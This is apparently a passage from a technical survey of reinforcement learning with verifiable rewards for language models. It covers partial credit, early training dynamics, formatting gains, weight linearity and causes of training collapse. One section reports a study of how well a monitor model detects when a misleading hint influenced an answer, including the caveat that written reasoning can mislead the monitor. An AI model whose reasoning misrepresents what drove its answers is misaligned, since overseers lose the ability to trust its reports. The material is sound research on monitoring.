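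When a model judges the answers, partial credit has a further advantage, because averaging several judgments reduces noise. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares one verdict on a whole response with the average of K verdicts on separate requirements. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), compared with at most 1/4 for a single verdict. Partial credit also introduces a bias toward incomplete answers, but the paper's theorem gives conditions under which the reduction in noise is certain to outweigh this bias.

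The theorem's conditions are demanding for incomplete answers. When a response meets two of three requirements and a judge is right about each requirement 90% of the time, the theorem guarantees a more accurate update only if the judge of whole responses would wrongly accept that response at least 48% of the time. For a response that meets one requirement, the figure is 22%. Partial credit may still help outside these limits, and in Dash and colleagues' experiments it raised scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points. The theorem also leaves out the benefit of having fewer uniform groups. But it suggests that with an exact checker, which has no noise to average away, partial credit is worthwhile only if that benefit outweighs the bias.

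Partial credit does less harm when the binary reward is kept alongside it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding the binary reward to the unweighted fraction of tests passed raised the Codeforces score from 29.4% to 35.8%, higher than the score with the binary reward alone. Combining the binary reward with their reweighted tests raised the score to 40.4%, and the share of uniform groups stayed below 25% for most of training.

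## What changes in the first steps of training

If a model already gets some answers right, its accuracy usually rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The first few dozen updates are similar across runs. The model learns to put its answer where the checker can read it, unfinished, repetitive and garbled responses become rarer, and the average response often gets shorter. These changes overlap, and how many steps they take depends on the batch size and the model's earlier training.

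### A healthy start

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most precise timing in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 128 questions per step, sampling eight answers to each. About 85% of the total improvement came in the first 15 steps, or roughly 15,000 answers. Average response length fell for the first 30 steps, whichever reward they used.

Xin and colleagues measured the longest repeated stretch of text in responses to MATH-500 questions during two training runs, one that rewarded correctness and one that rewarded only format and length. Both runs started from the same weights, and the initial responses were highly repetitive. Much of the repetition was one answer box after another. In both runs, repetition fell sharply within 15 steps and stayed low afterwards. Repetitive output at step 0 is therefore not a sign of a failing run if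 it soon disappears.

Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 12,000 mathematics problems in 93 steps, with about 130 problems per step and four answers to each. Test scores and pass@4 stopped improving before step 30. Scores levelled off after up to twice as many steps as in Xin and colleagues' run, but after about the same number of answers. The two runs used different models and data, so the match may be a coincidence.

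Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, followed a GRPO run for about 1,000 steps and counted three kinds of defective response: those with no answer box or more than one, those with garbled or repetitive text, and those that mixed languages. All three became rarer while accuracy was rising fast. Digits, operators and mathematical commands became more frequent. The model also became more certain about when to avoid tokens irrelevant to the task, such as "whim" and "flirt".

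Responses often grow longer again later in training. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which responses first shrink while the model learns basic skills, then lengthen as it learns to plan. The lengthening does not always follow. The model that Xin and colleagues trained on correctness still gave short responses at the end of its 100 steps, and only the model with a length reward started writing more. Their limit of 3,072 tokens left little room for long reasoning anyway.

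### How much of the early gain is formatting

A model can gain accuracy by solving more problems or by presenting its solutions in a form the checker can parse. Training a second model on format alone can separate these effects. Xin and colleagues did this by giving a reward of 1 to any response with valid mathematics in its answer box, even if the answer was wrong. For the first 15 steps, this model's accuracy matched that of the model trained on correctness. It then stalled and had barely improved further by step 100.

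The table gives final accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems. The last column shows the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correctness.

| Model | Before | Correctness reward | Format-only reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
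| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

The share varies too much to support a general figure such as 85%. It is high for all three Qwen models, and the Qwen family also improved with random rewards. Adding a reward for moderate length raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 56.8, above the model trained on correctness, but more than half of that lead comes from answering two more of the 30 AIME questions correctly.

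The scores also depend on the decoding method. All these scores use greedy decoding, which put the untrained 7B model at 50.8% on MATH-500. With sampling, the same model scored 61.7%. The correctness-trained model scored between 73% and 75% with either method, so about half of its apparent gain disappears when the untrained model uses sampling. Greedy decoding tends to get stuck in loops, which may explain the untrained model's low greedy score.

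The sampled results also allow a rough split of the accuracy gain between better formatting and more correct answers. As long as the checker credits only well-formatted responses, overall accuracy is the share of responses that are well formatted times the accuracy among them. Before training, 87.3% of responses were well formatted and overall accuracy was 61.7%, so accuracy among well-formatted responses was 71%. After training on correctness, 95.0% were well formatted and overall accuracy was 74.0%, so accuracy among them was 78%. Better formatting alone would have raised overall accuracy to 67.1%, which accounts for 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained. The other 6.9 points came from higher accuracy among well-formatted responses. With the format-only reward, that accuracy rose by only about two points.

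Another control scores the same responses twice, so it needs no second training run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for 100 GRPO steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. Strict scoring accepted only an answer that followed a required marker, four hash signs. Lenient scoring used the marked answer if there was one and otherwise the last number in the response. The gain in strict accuracy is therefore the gain in lenient accuracy plus the gain from using the marker.

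| Model | Strict score, before → after | Lenient gain | Share of strict gain due to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% → 75.4% | +4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% → 41.5% | +5.2 | 84% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% → 85.4% | +4.1 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% → 91.6% | −0.2 | 101% |

Without any training, a reworded prompt raised the strict score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 11.1% to 54.4%. The last number in a response is not always the model's final answer, so Chang and colleagues had people label responses in three settings. In those settings too, the strict score rose by more than the number of correct answers. But GSM8K is easy for some of these models. Qwen2.5-7B already scored above 91% under lenient scoring, so it had little left to learn except the marker.

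A model can keep using the format it learned in training even when asked for a different one. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put answers in a box and then asked for the hash marker, the share of responses with a marked answer fell from 95% to between 21% and 60% in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth.

Finished models show the same effect on some benchmarks. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored four published 7-billion-parameter models and their base models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when answers were extracted with programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points when boxed and unboxed answers were treated alike. On mathematics, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, so the box made almost no difference. Boxing also explained only about 2% of the gain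 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. With only one such pair of base and trained models, it is unclear whether size, training recipe or base model accounts for this small share.

Some early improvement goes beyond formatting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on hard questions, the reasoning behind correct answers improved substantially early in training, at least on the questions they classed as learnable. *Segmentation before Answering* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and had already learned its output format in a supervised stage. Its format reward was high from the first step of reinforcement learning, but its accuracy reward rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

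In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B across 13 training checkpoints using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.93 at distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones at the final-answer token, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. The model's internal ability to distinguish flawed reasoning from sound reasoning also stayed about the same. This fits the view that training mostly changes how the model reports answers. But accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to detect.

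Better formatting explains most of the early gain when a model can already solve the problems but cannot present its answers in the required format, and little of it when the model already knows the format. Rescoring the saved responses from steps 0 and 50 with a more lenient answer parser shows how much of the gain came from formatting.

### A fast rise, then a plateau

Deng and colleagues divide their run into a rising stage and a plateau. In the plateau, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. Larger changes fell mainly on tokens where the model's prediction was still uncertain, such as points where a solution could branch. Numbers and mathematical symbols were the largest group among the most-changed tokens, but only narrowly, at 3.9% against 3.1% to 3.4% for other kinds. The evidence that late learning is concentrated on a few tokens is much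 stronger than the evidence about which kinds of tokens change most.

Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, found a similar plateau when they trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on mathematics problems. The models were Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 3 and 7 billion. Reward rose slowly during the first 10% of an epoch (one pass over the data), sharply between 10% and 20%, and very little after that. About 70% to 80% of the total gain came before the plateau.

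This S-shape is what a steady rise in the log-odds of success would produce. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the plateau to the weak signal from groups with nearly equal rewards. They also propose a general formula for the reward after *t* steps of a model of size *M*:

$$R(t,M) = R_{\text{steady}}\left(1 - e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right)$$

The curve is steepest at t = 0, so it cannot reproduce the slow start that they report. It describes the levelling-off at best.

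They advise stopping after 70% to 80% of an epoch. That is cautious if reward really flattens at 20%, but they measured only training reward, which does not show whether accuracy on new questions is still improving. They also give their timing in fractions of an epoch without a batch size, so readers cannot convert it into updates or answers for another run.

Other runs level off at very different points. In *BAPO* (2026), the correctness reward of a search agent built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 0.3 to 0.5 in 60 steps, then rose more slowly. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), trained on correctness alone, kept improving until about step 2,000, and even then it scored below a smaller published agent. A plateau shows that a particular model has stopped gaining from a particular reward and set of questions, but the model may still improve a lot with others.

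A plateau can also come before a second rise. Hu and colleagues describe a theoretical account in which training first reinforces good choices that the model already samples often, and better but rarer choices become more likely only after the model has sampled long enough to find them.

### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

The accuracy curve bends during training, but the weights change at a surprisingly even rate. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training and measured the fit with R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. In their main run, typical values were near 0.8, and over 70% of weights exceeded 0.7. Typical values were about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. A random walk with no overall direction would average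 about 0.44, so the higher values under reinforcement learning indicate that the weights move in a consistent direction.

The log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts changed almost as steadily. For example, "wait" and "but" became more likely and "alternatively" less likely. The pattern held in 13 set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms.

Accuracy levels off even when log-odds keep rising steadily, so straight paths are compatible with a flattening accuracy curve. Average accuracy can flatten at 40% if accuracy on most individual questions is close to either 0% or 100%.

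Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise in the training signal. Since every token in an answer gets the same advantage, most of the detail cancels out over many answers and only the most common successful patterns add up. They prove that GRPO's average update stays close to a fixed direction, the average score vector of the correct answers at the start of training, as long as the weights have not moved far. To test the explanation, they added random noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added much more noise.

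If weights move in straight lines, an early stretch of training should predict a later model. From checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁, the predicted weights at a later step t′ are

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta = \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}$$

Predicting step 900 from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 means moving three times as far in the same direction (β = 3). Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved up to about β = 3 and then declined, because any error in the direction grows with the distance.

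Alternating real training with extrapolation limits this error. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100. This is the paper's headline speedup of 6.1 times. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps on a more cautious schedule of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, a speedup of only 1.6 times. When both methods used the same number of real steps, extrapolation averaged 1.0 to 2.1 points higher than ordinary training across four benchmarks.

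However, linearity is a poor test of whether a run is healthy. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30%, yet the weights still moved in nearly straight lines. Most of their models had learned to write long reasoning before the run began. One run that started directly from a base model showed the same pattern, but it is weak evidence about the first 15 steps, when much of the formatting changes.

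### Reasoning that is easier to monitor

Early training can also make a model's written reasoning a better guide to what influenced its answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favors option B. A second language model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 60% and clears 90% scores 0.54.

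Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 800 steps, with a batch size of 128 and 16 answers per question. The table shows score changes averaged over both models.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
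| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are probably too high. Each one uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and the late figure is measured from that peak, so random variation raises the early figure and lowers the late one. Random variation is less likely to explain the difference between kinds of training data. After 600 steps on other domains, a further 600 steps on instruction-following data raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57.

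Better performance did not reliably accompany better monitorability. On mathematics, raising the response limit in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved accuracy but lowered the monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. The score was higher when the answer drew more on the prompt and tended to be lower when the answer drew more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a false sense of security, because a model could mention the hint in its reasoning even if that reasoning did not produce the answer.

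### What an early curve can predict

A short run is a good test of the set-up. Within 15 to 30 steps at the batch sizes above, defective responses should become rarer and length should settle. If accuracy rises with a strict reader but not with a lenient one, the model has mostly learned the format. The extrapolation experiments show that a few hundred steps can also indicate the direction of later change.

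Short runs are much less reliable for choosing between methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compares three rewards: exact match, word overlap with the correct answer, and word overlap plus a format bonus. Word overlap plus the bonus led in two runs that ended at steps 180 and 230. In a third run, which continued to step 310, word overlap alone reached the highest score of all, and the exact-match reward improved only late. The runs used different random seeds, which may explain part of the difference, but a comparison that stopped at step 180 would have missed the late improvement. MaxRL's lead over GRPO on GSM8K also appeared late.

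A flat reward curve is also ambiguous. Among the faulty checkers that Egashira and colleagues built, the one that rejected English answers only delayed learning, while the one that accepted roughly right answers caused a lasting plateau. The reward curve alone may not distinguish the two until much later, but checking a few dozen responses by hand can show whether the checker is rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones.

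The model may still be changing even when accuracy has really stopped rising. The agent in *BAPO* also earned rewards for admitting ignorance. It said "I don't know" in 20% of cases at the start, 5% at step 60 and more than 25% later, while its correctness reward was growing only slowly. In Wu's runs, scores were flat from step 30, but the text the model wrote after its answer kept getting shorter. Most of this extra text came from a few extremely long responses, many containing code, and these responses became steadily rarer.

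Accuracy does not reflect that improvement, because the answer is already boxed before the unnecessary text begins. Average length barely changes either. If 2% of responses continue for 1,000 tokens after the answer, they add only 20 tokens to the average, and halving the number of such responses lowers it by only 10. Logging the longest responses separately, or the share that reach the length limit, makes the change visible.

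## Why some runs become unstable

Researchers use the word "collapse" for at least four different problems in RLVR, and each can occur without the others.

| Name | What happens | How it can occur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage collapse | Most groups are uniform and give no signal | A model that fails every question simply stays as it was |
| Entropy collapse | Samples hardly differ | A model gives the same correct answer every time |
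| Performance collapse | True accuracy falls sharply and stays low | A faulty checker rewards varied, readable wrong answers |
| Degenerate text | Output becomes repetitive or garbled | The garbled text follows a correct answer, which still earns its reward |

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw text degenerate in this way while training mixture-of-experts models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. One version of their format reward required only tags around the reasoning. The model kept writing garbled text after its answer, so responses grew quickly while the reward stayed flat. They fixed this by giving credit only to responses that ended right after the answer.

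A failing run does not always lose entropy either. In the runs that *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes, entropy shot up as training broke down.

A run is *stable* over a given number of updates if true accuracy, measured with a reliable checker, shows no sharp and lasting fall. A run that plateaus or never learns anything is therefore stable. The number of updates matters because a run can fail late, as one of Tang and colleagues' runs did at around step 2,700.

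### Steps that are too large

An update can point in the right direction and still lower accuracy if it goes too far. Consider a model with one adjustable parameter. Raising it by η multiplies the weight of each answer by e^(ηx), where x is a fixed number for that answer, and the model then rescales the weights into probabilities. The correct answer has x = 1. Of the probability on wrong answers, 80% belongs to answers with x = 0 and 20% to answers with x = 4. The average x is 1 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, so raising the parameter slightly improves accuracy. The odds of success change by a factor of

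$$\frac{e^{\eta}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{4\eta}}$$

When accuracy starts at 50%, a step of 0.1 raises it to 50.2%, but a step of 0.5 lowers it to 42% and a step of 1 lowers it to 19%. The wrong answers with x = 4 are rare at first but grow much faster than the correct one.

Suk and Duan show that the same thing can happen in general. Let Δμ be the Gradient Gap's component along the update direction. A small step η then changes the log-odds by about ηΔμ. The next term in the expansion is proportional to η²(V⁺ − V⁻), where V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances of the score vectors along that direction among correct and wrong answers. If V⁻ is larger, this term is negative and outweighs the first when η is large enough. They consider a larger V⁻ likely in practice, since there are usually many ways to be wrong and only a few to be right.

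They prove one theorem about safe steps and another about dangerous ones. Let G be a limit on the length of the score vectors and L a limit on how fast they change as the parameters move. If every step satisfies

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta\mu}{2(L + 8G^2)}$$

and also stays below a fixed limit that depends on L, the log-odds rise by at least half the sum of all the ηΔμ. In the other direction, they construct a problem in which Δμ is always positive, yet a constant step of at least 60Δμ/(L + G²), again up to a fixed limit, lowers accuracy at every update until it reaches zero. Suk and Duan call the threshold sharp, but under the second theorem's assumptions the two bounds differ by a factor of at least 540. The theorems establish how the threshold scales and leave its exact position open.

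The safe step also depends on answer length and accuracy. It is roughly proportional to Δμ(1 − p)/T, where T is the typical length of an answer, so doubling the length halves it. GRPO's step is proportional to Δμ√(p(1 − p))/T, because GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer and divides by the standard deviation. It adjusts correctly for length but not for accuracy. Relative to the safe step, GRPO's step is three times as large at 90% accuracy as at 50%, and ten times as large at 99%. If an algorithm divides by neither length nor the standard deviation, its steps shrink fast enough near perfect accuracy but do not shrink for longer answers.

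Suk and Duan suggest that overshooting near 100% may explain why GRPO runs level off below perfect accuracy. This is only a hypothesis, because the factor 1 − p appears in the condition that guarantees safety and not in the theorem about failure. The theory also covers only one question at a time, but a real batch contains questions with very different safe steps.

Their experiments test the log-odds argument much better than the threshold. In a simulation with 100 possible actions and a constant step of 0.1, success followed the predicted S-shaped curve when plotted against the accumulated Gradient Gap. Some test cases improved quickly, while others never did. GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems showed a similar relationship between the accumulated gap and accuracy. But Suk and Duan did not vary the step size in the language-model runs, so the results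 do not show where the threshold lies or whether crossing it causes collapse.

Other experiments suggest that language models tolerate moderate changes in the learning rate but not large ones. When Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter model with learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶, reward and response length ended up about the same. A rate of 10⁻⁵, more than three times the highest of these, lowered accuracy in Wang and colleagues' linear-dynamics runs.

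The optimizer's other settings also affect the step size. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that most gradients in training its 456-billion-parameter reasoning model were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. With a common default constant of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ moves by only a millionth of the learning rate per update. With the paper's constant of 10⁻¹⁵, it moves by about 91% of the learning rate. The paper also reports that unsuitable Adam settings could prevent training from converging.

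### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most RLVR systems use two programs. The *inference engine*, or sampler, generates answers quickly. The trainer recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens and updates the weights. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations.

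This difference biases training. Suppose two tokens are equally good continuations, and the trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler chooses the first 60% of the time. For a model with one parameter, the first token's score is +0.5 and the second's is −0.5. If both have an advantage of +1, the average update should be zero, but it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training favors the first token only because the sampler chose it more often. If both have an advantage of −1, the average update is −0.1, which moves the trainer further from the sampler.

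*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this unwanted part of the update the *drift*. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove the drift, because advantages then average zero over the whole group but still tend to be positive after a promising start to an answer and negative after a mistake.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that the mismatch can cause collapse by itself. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. Both were used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE and a batch size of 512. With vLLM, accuracy began to fall after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 dropped from 0.293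 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score reached 0.534.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed more slowly under GRPO with a batch size of 64. With vLLM, its training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model led to the same conclusion.

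### Reducing the mismatch or correcting for it

One remedy is to make the two programs agree more closely. MiniMax-M1's developers found during training that the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only about 0.9 and that the reward did not rise. They traced the problem to unusually large values in the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. Computing this layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise. Tang and colleagues use 32-bit numbers in the output layer and in one step of the attention layers, because both involve exponentials, which magnify rounding errors. For example, an error of 0.1 in a token's score changes its odds by more than 10%.

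Another remedy is to correct the update with *importance weights*. Each token's gradient is multiplied by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.5/0.6 and 0.5/0.4, and the unwanted update disappears. But exact weights can be very large when the two programs disagree sharply. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that in one trained model exact weighting raised their theoretical limit on the noise in the gradient more than twentyfold. Practical methods therefore restrict the weights:

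- **Truncated importance sampling** limits large weights to a fixed maximum, such as 2.
- **IcePop** ignores a token completely if its weight lies outside a fixed range. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which introduced the method for the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, uses a range of 0.5 to 5.
- **Calibrated importance sampling**, the method proposed by Yu and colleagues, sets the maximum at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. With λ = 1, the maximum is 1.9 for a token at 10% and 1.01 for a token at 99%.

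The same shift in log-odds changes the weight of an unlikely token much more than that of a likely one. A fixed maximum therefore mostly restricts unlikely tokens, even when the disagreement about them is not unusual. The last method allows for this difference. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, their method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models.

Truncated importance sampling and IcePop have almost the same effect on some tokens to which the sampler and trainer give very different probabilities. *LongCat-Next* describes tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer as little as 0.01. At a trainer probability of 0.01, the token's weight is at most 0.025, so truncated importance sampling nearly removes it and IcePop removes it completely. The methods differ more when the trainer's probability is over five times the sampler's,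 because truncation keeps the token with a limited weight while IcePop discards it.

Tang and colleagues compared three set-ups on their 104-billion-parameter model. The uncorrected run collapsed within about 800 steps, and adding IcePop delayed the collapse to about step 2,700. The third run stayed stable. It weighted each token by the trainer's current probability divided by the probability the sampler had recorded, capped at 5 with no minimum.

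This result does not show that the third method is always better than IcePop. *Every Step Evolves* reports that IcePop kept Ring-1T stable when plain GRPO did not, and that it beat truncated importance sampling on a smaller model. But Ring-1T had already learned to reason from worked solutions. Tang and colleagues started from a pretrained model and used an algorithm that deliberately strengthens unlikely tokens, so their run was probably harder for any correction to stabilize.

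### Samplers with outdated weights

Mismatch between the sampler and trainer can also arise because their weights differ. Large systems often let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates, so that neither has to wait. Li and colleagues compared this with purely numerical mismatch by training Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, with 64 puzzles per step and eight answers to each. They used one sampler with current weights but 8-bit numbers, and another that never updated its initial weights. They tested importance weights and *score centering*, which subtracts the sampler's average score vector at each position to remove the drift.

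| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training with a matching sampler raised this to 46.5%. Score centering fully compensated for the 8-bit sampler, but no correction did so for the outdated sampler.

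Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each mismatch changes over time. The numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 nats per token, so it biased every update by about the same amount. The gap due to old weights grew with every update. A biased update also moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

Importance weights counteract this only while they remain fairly even. A standard measure of evenness is the *effective sample size*, which, as a fraction of the batch, is 1 divided by the average squared weight when the weights average 1. If 10% of tokens have a weight of 4 and the rest have a weight of 2/3, the effective sample size is half the batch. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, it fell below half at step 11, the same step at which the model began to diverge from normal training. Li and colleagues therefore recommend copying the current weights to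 the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. Doing so prevented collapses in the larger model that correcting individual tokens did not prevent.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are more fragile

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change the choice, and the token then passes through different weights in the sampler and the trainer. Yu and colleagues found that large disagreements between the sampler and the trainer were much more common in such a model than in a *dense* one, which uses all its weights for every token. They were even more common when the sampler and the trainer chose different experts in more layers. One remedy is to record the sampler's choices and make the trainer use the same experts.

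The mismatch also grows faster in mixture-of-experts models. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measured it as the standard deviation of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over the same number of updates, it rose by 88% in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by 2% in a dense 7-billion-parameter model. This difference helps reconcile Li and colleagues' finding that the numerical gap stayed constant in small dense models over 40 steps with a theorem in *Every Step Evolves* in which the gap grows exponentially under certain conditions.

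The sampler gets the new weights after every step, so it is puzzling that a rounding error grows at all. Dong and colleagues argue that systematic errors in how training weights the tokens push the model toward parameters at which the mismatch between the two programs is larger. They tested this with a version of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens and had shown no unusual growth in the mismatch. When they multiplied the weight of tokens with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3, the mismatch began to grow, and it grew faster with larger multipliers. Random changes with an average of zero had no such effect. This is good evidence that systematic errors matter more than random ones, but it does not explain why these particular errors increase the mismatch.

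In their experiments, stricter clipping of individual tokens made the mismatch grow faster, and an upper limit of 1.2 was worse than DAPO's 1.28. Tang and colleagues, however, found that DAPO was less stable than GRPO, and that a method that never discards a token was the least stable of the three. The methods that learned faster in their comparison were also less stable. The two teams used different models and starting points, and Tang and colleagues compared whole algorithms rather than clipping limits alone, so neither result settles how the clipping limit should be set.

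A run that has started to fail is difficult to recover. Dong and colleagues report that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent collapse. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by returning to the pretrained model and fine-tuning it on short, correct answers from the reinforcement-learned model. This preserved most of what the reinforcement-learned model had learned and greatly reduced the mismatch.

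### The dispute over the KL penalty

Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model also collapsed when they removed the KL penalty. The mismatch between sampler and trainer grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. The run was stable with a penalty of β = 0.0001, although many successful recipes use none.

| Run | Starting point | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 104B | Pretrained model | None | Crash |
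| Tang and colleagues, 104B | Pretrained model | 0.0001 | Stable |
| Tang and colleagues, second stage | Model fine-tuned on its own best answers | None | Stable |
| *Every Step Evolves*, Ring-1T | Model fine-tuned on worked solutions | None | Stable with IcePop |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Model fine-tuned on worked solutions | None | Succeeded after several fixes |
| *DAPO* | Dense pretrained model | None | Succeeded |

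The starting point alone cannot explain the difference, because DAPO also began with a pretrained model. But DAPO's model was dense, which makes a growing mismatch less likely. The successful mixture-of-experts runs without a penalty all began with fine-tuning, and their developers took other measures against the mismatch. The most plausible explanation is that the penalty is needed when nothing else controls the mismatch. However, Tang and colleagues tested the penalty and their importance weights in separate comparisons, so it is unclear whether better weights would have prevented the crash without a penalty.

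A penalty this small hardly limits accuracy, according to Dymetman's formula. It may still prevent slow changes that the reward neither encourages nor discourages, which could otherwise build up over thousands of updates. Tang and colleagues replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how quickly the model changed more than how far it could eventually move. Mellum 2's 100-step run without a penalty is too short to provide much evidence about such slow changes.

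### When pushing down wrong answers lowers right ones

Making a wrong answer less likely can also make a right one less likely, an effect known as *likelihood displacement*. Suppose that at some position the correct token has a probability of 5%, wrong token A has 5%, and wrong token B has 90%. The model samples A, and training lowers its probability. In a model that adjusts each token's score separately, the update also raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so B's score rises the most. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, B is more likely than before, while the log-probability of A has fallen by about 1.7 times the step size and that of the correct token by about 0.7 times.

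If the model samples B instead, the correct token gains about 0.1 times the step size. Since the model samples B 18 times as often as A, the correct token gains on average, as the gradient identity implies. Displacement is therefore mainly a risk when a few samples dominate an update, or when training reuses old samples that no longer reflect the model's probabilities. Negative updates are not harmful in themselves, and Nie and colleagues' fixed baseline relies on them in all-wrong groups.

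A related problem appeared in the training of MiniMax-M1 when the maximum response length was increased in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in each stage, the ends of long responses turned into garbled text. Wrong answers had grown longer much faster than right ones and often reached the limit, so most of the training signal near the end of long responses was negative. A negative signal lowers the probability of the sampled tokens but does not indicate which tokens should replace them.

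The researchers responded by cutting off repetitive responses early, changing how the loss averaged over tokens and answers, and setting stricter limits on gradients and importance weights. Since they made these changes together, it is unclear which helped most. The case shows that too many negative updates can damage the text a model generates, but the researchers did not measure whether the probability of correct answers fell.

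### A poorly initialised critic

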